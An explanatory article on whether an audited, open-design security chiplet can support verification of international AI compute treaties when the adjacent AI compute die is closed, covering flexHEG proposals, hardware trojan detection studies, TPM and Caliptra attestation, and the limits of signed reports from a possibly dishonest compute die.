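# What an audited security chiplet can prove when the AI compute die beside it is closed

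## What is a security chiplet, and what does auditing it cover?

A chiplet is a small silicon die designed to work with other dies in one package; the Open Compute Project's *Proposed Standardization of Chiplet Models for Heterogeneous Integration* gives a similar definition. A security chiplet performs security tasks for the other dies, such as storing secret keys, checking software before it starts, or watching for signs of an attack.

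Some proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would use such a die as a source of evidence. Suppose that two rival states agree to cap the computing power either may use to train an AI model. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither wants to open its data centres or chip designs to the other. Experts from both sides could inspect one small security die with a public design, and manufacturers could then put a copy into the housing of every AI processor the agreement covers. The design of the large die beside it, which does the AI arithmetic, would remain a trade secret. The parties would then have good grounds to trust the small die but no grounds to trust the large one, which does nearly all the computing that the agreement limits.

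### Inside the package

Data centres train and run AI models on accelerators, processors that specialise in large volumes of matrix arithmetic. An accelerator is a package, a single housed component containing several dies wired together. The compute die does the arithmetic. It is very large and is made in a leading-edge factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Beside the compute die are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model and its intermediate results. The bottom layer of each stack is called the base die. The compute die and the memory stacks sit on the interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. An ordinary interposer contains only wires, while an active interposer also contains logic.

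The package also has external links, which differ greatly in speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the H100's memory traffic at about 3 terabytes per second. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes per second. PCIe, the standard connection through which data reaches the wider network, carries 128 gigabytes per second. Monitoring the memory traffic therefore means keeping up with more than twenty times PCIe's data rate. Large training runs also use many packages. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s.

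In the usual layout, the memory stacks and the outside links both connect to the compute die. A security die added to this layout is outside the path of that traffic unless the designers route the wires through it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The fullest proposal for an auditable security component is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early design. A three-part series commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, followed in April 2025. The series' overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), combines a guarantee processor with an enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from physical interference. The guarantee processor is open-source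 and general-purpose, and it observes what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules.

The guarantee processor is attractive because it would keep sensitive data private. It would examine the data locally and release only a signed conclusion, for example that a certain model took fewer than some number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of arithmetic work) to train. The verifier would see neither the model nor the exact count. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows traces of tampering is enough if the purpose is only to verify what has already happened. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules, because a state could break such a promise openly.

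They leave open where the guarantee processor should sit. It could be part of the compute die, a reprogrammed network card, a plug-in device or a standalone chiplet. Here, "security die" means the standalone chiplet. Putting the processor on the compute die would make its signals much harder for an attacker to intercept, but deep integration makes an outside audit difficult and ties the design to one maker's product. A separate die is easier to inspect and reuse, but its connections to whatever it is supposed to monitor are longer and more exposed.

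No product on the market and no agreement between states appears to use such a die. Alongside the 2024 design, there was an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, but the designers did not intend this version to meet all their security requirements. In an undated essay, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop a prototype that works in a realistic environment, and doubts that industry would build one unprompted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an integrated version would displace older accelerators in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated enclosed guarantee processors as an option under consideration for high-assurance international verification, and suggested simpler counters on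 existing chips for domestic rules in the meantime.

### What an audit involves

Chipmakers routinely put old and new silicon in one package. AMD, for example, sells processors that it says combine chiplets from several manufacturing processes. Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, compared the cost of a separate security die made on a 65-nanometre process, which is roughly twenty years old, with the cost of building security features into 7-nanometre silicon. In their model, the chiplet became cheaper once a maker offered more than six variants of a product, since the same security die can serve them all. They also simulated the slowdown from moving security checks off the main chip, and concluded that only infrequent checks should move. This is a problem for a treaty monitor, which would ideally watch everything.

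For rival states, the cost matters less than the separation of the guarantee processor from the compute die. A guarantee processor can be small and simple, it does not need top performance, and its makers can publish its design without giving away trade secrets, as Petrie and Aarne point out. None of this is true of the compute die, which contains far more circuitry and whose design gives its maker a commercial advantage. The old manufacturing process also helps, because larger features are easier to image under a microscope and more countries have factories that can produce them.

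An audit has two parts. Reviewers check the published design and its code for errors and hidden functions, and inspectors scan or take apart randomly chosen finished dies to see whether the silicon matches the publication. Because inspectors examine only a sample, they may miss altered dies. If a manufacturer has altered one die in a hundred, and a scan always recognises an altered die, inspectors who scan 300 dies have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every altered one. If the manufacturer has altered only one in a thousand, that chance rises to about 74%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch wholesale substitution but can easily miss a few altered dies.

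Reading the design may not reveal a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-running speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were open to public study. They suggest that the parties justify every design choice to one another or design the component together from scratch. Failing that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the outputs disagreed. They expect logic and firmware to be much easier to check after the fact than physical protections.

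### Prover, verifier and the dishonest compute die

The prover is the state whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the state that wants evidence of it. Under a mutual treaty, every party is both. Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries, meaning parties that will cheat only if they expect not to be caught, because verification is pointless against a state that breaks a treaty openly. Evidence for a treaty can therefore be imperfect and still work, as long as it makes a state that is considering cheating expect to be caught. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to such a task, and it might also help design the hardware meant to constrain it.

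Attestation is a device's signed statement about itself or about what it has recorded. The device signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that key and hasn't been altered since. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. A prover can also make a commitment by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, before it learns what the verifier will ask. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but the prover can no longer swap in different data.

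Every scheme of this kind depends on a root of trust, a component that everybody assumes behaves correctly. Here, that component is the security die. The compute die is not trusted in this way, and the cautious assumption is that it may report false state, disobey commands or misroute data, whether because of its design, its firmware or some hidden function. The work at issue is either declared, meaning the prover has reported it, or undeclared.

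### Three conditions from 1972

A standard for judging such an arrangement has existed for half a century. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked on a problem of the US Air Force: people with different security clearances had to share one computer, and one of them might write hostile programs. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

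- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run without the check, then those programs are part of the security apparatus themselves, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

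Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but that check was suspended while the operating system handled input and output for the user, so it was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would avoid this problem, but the monitor would then have between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

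A security die in an AI package faces the same problem. An audit handles the smallness requirement well, since a small open design is meant to meet it. It handles tamper-proofing only in part. Reviewers can confirm, for instance, that the design resists voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the right instant to make a chip accept a forged signature. They cannot know what the prover's engineers will do to a particular unit during years in the prover's own building. Auditing the security die alone also cannot establish whether the system always invokes it. That depends on the package wiring and on the compute die, which may start a job without involving the security die or send data by a route the security die cannot observe. By Anderson's reasoning, the compute die is then part of the security apparatus, and it is neither small nor open. Anderson also assumed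 that the hardware worked properly and focused on hostile programs, whereas in the treaty case the hardware itself is under suspicion.

### Where the security die depends on its neighbour

The dependence takes three forms. The first is that the compute die reports its own state. Most of what a verifier would like to know, such as the number of operations performed or the program in use, originates as signals inside the compute die, which then passes them on. Petrie and Aarne list instructions, performance counters, memory contents, network traffic and power draw as possible data sources, and note that a record of instructions is informative only if the accelerator executes them. Reading memory directly may not avoid the problem, because a request that passes through several components gives a sophisticated attacker a chance to forge the reply. Power draw is harder to falsify without physical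 changes.

The compute die also carries data to memory and to other accelerators. This data normally doesn't pass through the security die, so a malicious compute die could send data to an undeclared partner without leaving a trace in the audited record. Some designs address this with an interlock, an audited component that the compute die's data has to pass through.

Finally, the compute die executes commands. A security die can refuse a licence or send a stop command, but the computation stops only if the circuits performing it respond as intended, or cannot run without something the security die withholds. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its accelerator unless the owner installs regular firmware updates, for example every three months. How firmly it can block the accelerator depends on this last step.

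### Seven claims

Treaties could rest on many kinds of evidence. These seven claims cover most of what the proposals offer, and each one can be tried against a dishonest compute die:

1. A registered chip is present: a particular accelerator on the treaty's list still exists and responds.
2. The chip is in a stated area, such as a declared data centre, and not at a secret site.
3. The chip carried out a stated computation correctly, so that the declared output really follows from the declared program and inputs.
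4. The chip exchanged data only with declared chips. Without this, a prover could join small permitted clusters into one large forbidden one.
5. Training compute stayed under a limit, which means adding up the work of every chip that contributed to a model.
6. Nothing undeclared ran on the chip during the period in question.
7. The chip stops without a valid licence.

These claims depend on the compute die to very different degrees. A security die can use its own key to confirm that it is present, whereas a count of training operations normally starts with figures from the compute die. Showing that nothing undeclared ran is a different kind of problem, because verifying ten reported jobs doesn't show whether an unreported eleventh ran. The licence claim concerns future conduct, possibly by a state that no longer hides its intentions. None of these claims concerns the purpose of a computation.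 Petrie and colleagues observe that a search for software vulnerabilities can look the same on the chip whether the operator means to fix them or exploit them.

Testing the claims in this way assumes that the audited die matches the design the parties reviewed, that it is still wired into the same package as the compute die it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody has extracted its keys or changed its circuits. That is a lot to assume. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Aarne and Petrie would add international oversight of production and a registry of chips, factories and data centres. The assumption is still useful because it separates tampering with the security die from dishonesty by the compute die. If a dishonest compute die can defeat a claim even when the security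 die is intact, a stronger enclosure will not fix the problem.

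## Why not audit the compute die as well?

The parties could try to audit the compute die in the same way as the security die. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as an unsolved research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by the research organisation RAND. One obstacle they list is that the verifier may trust neither the company that designed a chip nor the factory that made it, particularly if the United States and China are verifying each other. They think extensive disclosure of designs and physical checks on the hardware could perhaps overcome this. Whether that would work depends on what inspectors would have to look for and how reliably they could find it.

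### How a compute die comes to be dishonest

If the designer built the misbehaviour in, the finished die matches its blueprint, and comparing the two reveals nothing. Reviewers would have to find the hidden function in the blueprint, which for an AI accelerator describes tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often assumes an honest designer and suspects only the factory. A dishonest designer may not need a hidden circuit, because it can publish false specifications. If a chip performs twice as many operations per second as its data sheet lists, every estimate of training compute that relies on the data sheet will be half the true figure. Inspectors could catch a large discrepancy by comparing the chip's speed with that of known chips. For a precise figure, they would have to work out the operations per clock cycle from scans of the silicon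 and measure the clock speed separately.

Someone may also alter an honest design during manufacture, or while the files are being sent to the factory. A malicious change to a circuit is called a hardware trojan. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out that a single person with access to the design files can insert some trojans by swapping a few components, and the factory will then produce the altered chip as usual.

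Firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, is a separate problem because it can change after the audit. Many chips have secure boot, which allows only firmware signed by the manufacturer to run. This keeps outsiders' code off the chip, but the manufacturer can still sign a new version after the audit. Secure boot also relies on firmware to check firmware, so malicious code at the first step could hide itself. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the memory that holds the first code a chip runs when it starts. Manufacturers often write this code permanently into the chip, so an attacker can't replace it electronically, but the manufacturer can't fix mistakes in it either, as Apple found with some of its phones.

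Commercial chips can also have functions that their makers don't publish, such as test modes or protection against copying, and inspectors may be unable to tell these from malicious ones. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes a method already in commercial use in which a maker gives some transistors a different electrical type from the one their shape suggests, so that a rival who photographs the chip will misread its logic. The paper's own trojan uses almost the same method. Finding disguised circuits in a compute die would therefore not show whether its maker was honest.

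Finally, a worn or defective die can return wrong results or lose records without anyone intending it. Sabotage can also resemble an accident. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trojan that makes a chip age faster, and the resulting failure would look like ordinary wear. A verifier that treats every fault as cheating will accuse honest provers, but accepting every fault as an accident gives dishonest ones an excuse.

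### Comparing chips with their blueprints

Of these problems, alteration during manufacture has the clearest test. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues published *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which tested whether photographs of real chips could reveal altered circuits. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the team had four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, and the design files for each. They could not alter finished chips, so one member altered the design files. The others looked for mismatches between the photographs and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

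The team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took thousands of pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. An algorithm compared the pictures with the files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that designers use as a building block, such as one that inverts a signal. The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. The algorithm wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells.

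Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with their own method, which compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The table gives both methods' results for the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another, six on each chip.

| Process | 2023 method: found / missed | 2023 method: false alarms | 2026 method: found / missed | 2026 method: false alarms |
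|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 / 0 | 136 | 6 / 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 / 0 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 / 0 | 11 | 6 / 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 / 3 | 343 | 6 / 0 | 91 |

The new method missed none of the changes, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misclassified bright specks in the images as vias and raised thousands of false alarms. The test was also small, with only six changes per chip. A saboteur would pick replacements that resemble the originals, which the 2023 team had not tried to do.

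Dorschel and colleagues therefore asked how alike two cells with different functions can look. They built an average picture of each type of cell from up to 50 examples, then scored every pair of the same width by the share of vias that lined up, with 1 meaning identical via patterns. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs scored 1. The 90 and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on and the other inverts it. The average score was also higher at 28 nanometres, at 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older processes. The team concluded that better microscopes alone won't remove the difficulty, because much of it lies in the cells themselves, and they expect the problem to grow on newer processes.

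The team made three such swaps in a 65-nanometre design of Ibex, a small processor, and two in a 28-nanometre design. In both, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected resources then always granted access. The team tested this only in design files and simulation, and their claim of invisibility covers only images like those in the dataset.

One remedy is to leave easily confused cells out of the chip's design, so that a swapped-in cell no longer looks like one that belongs there. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The parties could easily adopt this rule for a security die because they control its design. For the compute die, the maker would have to redo the layout under the same rule and then give it to foreign inspectors.

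Both studies also depend on an assumption that the parties to a treaty can't make. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design contained nothing malicious when it left the design company, and that the attacker only swaps cells from the standard library. They write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unrestricted control over production. A state with a leading-edge factory on its territory might come close to that level of control.

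### Changes below the wiring

Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that such an attacker could change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to parts of the silicon, and the type of dopant determines how each transistor behaves. An inverter has one transistor that connects its output to the power supply and another that connects it to ground. By switching the dopant type in the right places, the team made an inverter whose output stays high whatever its input. The metal and polysilicon layers, which inspectors normally photograph, stay the same.

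They applied this to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator keeps two secret 128-bit values, a key and a counter, and encrypts the counter with the key to produce each output. The altered version fixes the whole key and all but *n* bits of the counter at values the attacker knows, so the attacker has to try only 2ⁿ possible outputs instead of 2¹²⁸. If *n* is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can search. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency.

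Devices use random numbers to create their secret keys, so an attacker who can predict a compute die's random numbers may be able to work out its signing key and forge its attestations. Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware trojan that had been found in real use at the time. Some microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect applying them evenly across a whole die to be costly and difficult. The same attack could target a security die, though a die that small would be easier to check.

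### From a test chip to an AI accelerator

None of the four chips in these studies is nearly as large as an AI compute die or has features nearly as small. As a rough estimate, if half of the H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells and half in memory arrays, and a cell averages ten transistors, the die would have about 4 billion cells, more than 2,500 times as many as the four test chips together. At the 2023 study's rate of roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to check about 1.3 million false alarms per die. At a minute each, that is about eleven years of work for one person, which a state could pay for. Missed changes are a bigger problem, because two swapped cells were enough to disable Ibex's protection.

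Inspecting the sampled chips would cost more than the chips themselves. Sampling 300 gives good odds of catching an alteration in one die in a hundred. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the sample would cost about $9 million. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, which inspectors have to remove and photograph one by one. Working on many copies in parallel, each stripped to a different layer, could save time but would destroy more chips and need more equipment. Inspectors would then have to show that the photographed layout implements the published design. Rerunning the designer's software might not reproduce the same layout, and modern design software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip.

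A thorough audit would also require the maker to disclose its design. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may hurt the maker less than it seems, since customers might value a more trustworthy product and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chipmakers' intellectual property. These arguments are unlikely to reassure a company that still profits from being a generation ahead.

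They also suggest a smaller audit, in which inspectors scan only a known security block within the compute die. This would take far less work, but the inspectors would then have to establish that the rest of the die depends on the block and that the block isn't a decoy. This is Anderson's second condition again, and meeting it means examining much of the circuitry that the smaller audit was supposed to avoid.

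An audit might also find a serious flaw that is expensive to fix, because makers can update some firmware but not the circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, so a state that found such a flaw in its installed chips would be under pressure to keep using them.

### Who fears what

How much of this matters to each party depends on where the compute die comes from. If it comes from the verifier's country, the prover mainly fears a backdoor, a function that the verifier's companies could have hidden in the die to track it, leak data or switch it off. The verifier has some reason to trust the die's reports in this case, although the prover has physical possession of the die and can attack it.

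A dispute over the H20, an Nvidia accelerator for the Chinese market, shows how hard such a fear is to settle. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of backdoors in it and provide supporting documents. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty in itself (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The regulator pointed to calls from US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor allowing remote access or control (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

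Probably no documents could have settled the question. Nvidia could show that a particular function exists, but to show that no such function exists it would have to open the whole design, and the regulator would then have to check that the chips on sale match it. The dispute also involved functions that a treaty might require. Two of the seven claims are that a chip is in a stated area and that it stops without a valid licence. A prover who finds an undisclosed version of either function will call it a backdoor. The same function would be acceptable if both sides knew about it, could inspect it and had agreed on who may use it. The two sides can't have that assurance with a closed compute die, even if its maker is telling the truth.

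If the die comes from the prover's country, the verifier is the one who has to worry. The die might underreport its work, outperform its specifications or send data to places that its records omit. Comparing samples with the blueprint helps little, because the prover may have shaped the blueprint. The designer normally also holds the key that authorises firmware updates, so the prover's side could change the die's behaviour at any time. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's key. Approval could then pass to the verifier, but the prover would again fear foreign control unless both sides had to approve each update.

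Using a die from a third country may help, because neither party has obvious control over its design. But each can suspect that the third state is working with the other party, or for itself, and neither can compel it to open its factories. A single package can raise all these worries at once, because different countries may design the compute die, manufacture it and assemble the package. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, report that one company designs and a second manufactures nearly all the dies in today's multi-die packages, and they expect more companies to become involved, some of them untrusted.

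If the parties don't trust the factory that makes the security die, that die may be compromised too. This problem is more manageable because the security die can be made on an older process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, for which it is realistic to commission a trusted domestic factory. Two rival states might trust different factories, but both factories could at least make the same small die, and the states could compare the results. They can't do the same with a leading-edge compute die. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with its own accelerators from several suppliers could still run identical work on them. A backdoor that changed the results on one of them would show up, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

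## What is a signed report worth if the compute die supplied the facts?

Even if the parties cannot audit the compute die, they can have the security die query it and sign the replies. Many proposals for monitoring AI hardware depend on such reports. For example, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would give regulators trustworthy measurements of the size of a computing job and how long the chips ran, without showing them the model. How far a verifier can rely on such a report depends on where its contents came from.

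### One report, step by step

Suppose the verifier wants a weekly report on one accelerator.

1. The verifier sends the security die a fresh random number and asks for the compute die's firmware version, the number of operations it has performed since the last report, and a hash of part of its memory.
2. The security die passes these requests to the compute die.
3. The compute die replies. It looks up its own firmware version, reads its own counters and calculates the hash itself.
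4. The security die puts the replies, the random number and the time into one record and signs it with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows that the record came from the security die and hasn't been altered since it was signed. Because the record contains the request's random number, the die must have signed it after the request arrived, so it can't be an old record sent again.

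All of this remains true if the compute die gave false replies in step 3. Suppose it performed 3 × 10²⁰ operations during the week and reported 1 × 10²⁰. The security die signs the lower figure, and the signature is valid. Inspectors who take the security die apart will find nothing wrong with it, because it worked as designed. A stronger signature scheme would not help, because the figure was already false when the security die signed it.

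The signed record does establish that the compute die gave these replies at this time. The prover can't withdraw or edit them afterwards, so if a defector or an inspector later finds different figures, the record is evidence of a false report. This matters to a covert adversary, but only if the other evidence turns up.

### How existing devices handle it

Security engineers have long worked with this division of labour. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small component that keeps a record of the software the machine loaded when it started. The Trusted Computing Group last updated the standard for TPMs, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, in March 2026. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* explains that firmware on the main processor hashes each piece of code, which engineers call measuring it, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM stores and reports the hash but doesn't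 examine the code.

A typical TPM has 24 registers for these hashes. Firmware can change a register only through an operation called extend:

new value = HASH(old value ‖ HASH(data))

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new hash, then hashes the result. Each value therefore depends on everything that came before, and code that runs later can't remove an earlier entry. The firmware also keeps a log of the entries, which a verifier can use to recalculate the final value.

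The arrangement works because each piece of code is measured before it runs. The first measurement is taken by what coreboot's *Measured Boot* calls the core root of trust for measurement. If an attacker replaces code later in the sequence, the code before it will already have recorded the replacement. But an attacker who controls the first code can make it send the TPM the hash of the approved software and then run something else, and the registers will hold exactly the values the verifier expects. The Trusted Computing Group assumes the first code is reliable, defining the root as an engine "capable of making inherently reliable integrity measurements", as quoted in OpenSecurityTraining's course slides.

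Even ordinary firmware can skip a measurement. In EDK II, an open-source firmware codebase, a platform can declare that an earlier component has already measured a block of code, and the measuring module then leaves that block out. This avoids duplicate measurements, but the TPM can't check whether the declaration is true.

TPM records also leave out most of what a treaty would need. TianoCore's rules exclude values that change from one boot to the next, such as the clock, the fan speed or the boot count, so they would also exclude a count of operations. At best, the record shows what the machine loaded, and the verifier has to infer what the machine did afterwards.

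Accelerators and network cards run their own firmware, which the main processor often can't measure. For these devices, the industry body DMTF has a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The computer requests a device's measurements, and the device returns hashes of its firmware and configuration, which it can sign with its own key. The computer may then store the answer in its TPM. That protects the answer from later changes, but the computer still relies on the device to report its own measurements accurately.

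GPU attestation, in which an accelerator signs statements about itself, has the same structure. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by the company EQTY Lab in which keys from the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs any code or data loaded later for training. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The signatures would be hard for outsiders to forge because the keys stay in protected hardware. But the GPU itself contains both its key and the circuitry that determines what the key signs.

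The value of such an attestation, like that of the die's other reports, therefore depends on whose industry made the chip. Even a verifier who trusts Nvidia had no assurance from the company, as of April 2025, that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Adding the security die's signature would not remove either limitation.

### What Caliptra needs from the chip around it

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers build into their own processors, is the closest existing example of a small, audited component inside a large proprietary chip. The Open Compute Project launched it in October 2022 and made its logic design and firmware publicly available, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed it for Microsoft in August and September 2023.

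CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, now maintains the design, and its specification, *Caliptra*, describes how the block learns what the chip is running. In the simpler of two modes, the chip and Caliptra start together. Permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of firmware and sends Caliptra the hash before running that firmware. Each piece then does the same for the next, and Caliptra signs a report of the hashes on request. Caliptra can hold only eight hashes until its own main firmware is running. If the chip sends more, attestation must stay off until the next full restart. The specification's list of threats to the system includes a chip that sends manipulated measurements.

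CHIPS Alliance also publishes a long table of requirements for companies that build Caliptra into a chip. Among other things, the surrounding chip must:

- hash all the changeable code and configuration it loads, and send Caliptra the hashes;
- signal correctly, over dedicated wires, whether it is in a debugging state that exposes its internals;
- load Caliptra's secret values directly from fuses (memory that a maker can write only once), with no debugging route for substituting others;
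- keep the key that unscrambles those values visible to Caliptra alone;
- supply a clock signal from an oscillator on the same die, and a source of randomness if Caliptra's internal generator is in use;
- tie Caliptra's power and reset signals to its own, since an attacker who could restart Caliptra alone could feed it a clean set of hashes;
- give every component that can reach Caliptra over the internal bus an identifier that no other component can use.

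For most entries in the table, the required evidence is a "statement of conformance", a written declaration by the company building the chip. Only five require a test on finished silicon, and all five concern fuses. A declaration is also enough for the duties to send every measurement and to signal the debugging state. This may be reasonable for a cloud company, which can sue a supplier or stop buying from it. Under a treaty, however, the declaration might come from the state whose compliance is in question.

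A separate security die would remove some of these dependencies, because it can have its own clock, fuses and random-number generator and report on them directly. It can't replace the hashes or the debugging signal, because only the compute die has that information. The Caliptra specification states that a root of trust must control a chip's configuration to measure and attest it, but the security die in an AI package would normally control none of the compute die's configuration.

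In Caliptra's newer mode, firmware arrives through an interface that Caliptra manages, and Caliptra checks and measures it before passing it to the chip's control processor. CHIPS Alliance (2025) published the final version of this subsystem, 2.1, in October 2025. A security die that worked this way could identify the firmware it delivered from its own measurement, without relying on the compute die to report it. Its signed report would still rest on the assumption that the compute die ran that firmware and did not switch to code hidden in its own permanent memory.

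### What a chiplet can observe from its place in the package

Williams and colleagues have a more general objection to putting the root of trust in a chiplet. In most such designs for multi-die packages, the chiplet checks that the other dies are genuine and oversees communication between them, but it can monitor only the messages that the network between the dies delivers to it. A malicious die can act where the chiplet receives no messages, and a trojan in the network itself could bypass the chiplet's defences. Even a perfect audit of the chiplet would not increase what it can monitor.

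In the usual layout of an AI package, the security die would observe very little of the compute die's activity. The compute die could move terabytes per second between its arithmetic units and its memory while the security die received a report of only a few kilobytes.

Seeing more of the traffic doesn't always reveal misconduct either. Williams and colleagues describe a trojan that overwrites another die's memory using only messages that the shared-memory rules permit. It listens for an address, requests exclusive ownership of it, collects the other dies' confirmations and then writes a false value, all while the shared-memory system appears to work normally. To catch this, a monitor needs a list of which die may use which addresses and has to check each request against it.

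Their alternative is to put such monitors in an active interposer, which the dies have to use to communicate with one another. The monitors could then observe much more traffic, but only between dies. They check for forbidden memory access and would not detect a compute die that performed three times as many operations as it reported.

### Grading the data sources

Petrie and Aarne list five data sources and suggest judging each partly by how much it depends on components that are open to attack or hard to audit. The table applies that test to the case where the compute die is dishonest.

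| Data source | What it could show | Where the signal comes from | Reliance on the compute die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Operation counts, memory and link use | Registers inside the compute die | Complete |
| Instructions | What kind of work the chip was asked to do | The host computer sends them and the compute die runs them | High: an outside device can record what arrives but not what runs |
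| Memory contents | The model's structure and current state | HBM, normally reached through the compute die | High in the usual layout, lower if an audited part reads the stacks directly |
| Network traffic | How accelerators share a job | Links leaving the package | Low for traffic that crosses an audited device, complete for the rest |
| Power use | Type of workload and unusual activity | The power supply | Low for the reading, higher for its interpretation |

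Performance counters are the most convenient source here because they provide the operation count needed for a cap on training compute. They are also the least reliable, because an outside component can get that count only from the compute die.

A record of instructions is somewhat better, because the instructions originate outside the accelerator and an audited component could copy them on the way in. However, the copy would not show whether the compute die runs them. It would also be hard to interpret. On Nvidia hardware, a proprietary driver turns developers' programs, called kernels, into machine instructions, and a verifier without access to the closed design would have to trust the maker's account of what those instructions do.

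Memory contents could reveal a lot, including the model's architecture. Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read HBM directly over PCIe, although as of April 2025 its confidential-computing mode blocked such reads. Even where the reads work, the replies could still be forged.

The reliability of network data depends on which links an audited device can monitor. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which carries traffic between server racks and which buyers can replace. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in Nvidia's racks of 72 accelerators. An audited card could count the bytes that pass through it without help from the compute die. But accelerators within the rack exchange data over NVLink through separate switches, and none of that traffic passes through the card.

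Power is the only source in the list that a meter can measure entirely from outside. One prototype of the flexHEG design already uses detailed power readings. Converting watts into operations is difficult because the verifier needs to know the compute die's efficiency, and the maker can understate that figure just as it can understate the die's speed.

### How hard is it to keep a false account consistent?

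Petrie and Aarne argue that several independent sources make cheating harder, because an attacker has to falsify all of them to avoid detection. They also suggest checking the other figures against power readings. This kind of cross-checking is the best reason to collect reports that nobody can verify individually.

The strength of a signed report depends on its sources being independent. Counter readings, execution logs and memory hashes from the same compute die are not, because the same firmware can make them all up to fit one false account. The easiest false account is that the chip ran the declared job. The size of the model and the amount of data determine the number of operations in a training step, so the firmware can calculate what accurate counters would have shown. It could also replay the figures from a week when the chip really did the declared work.

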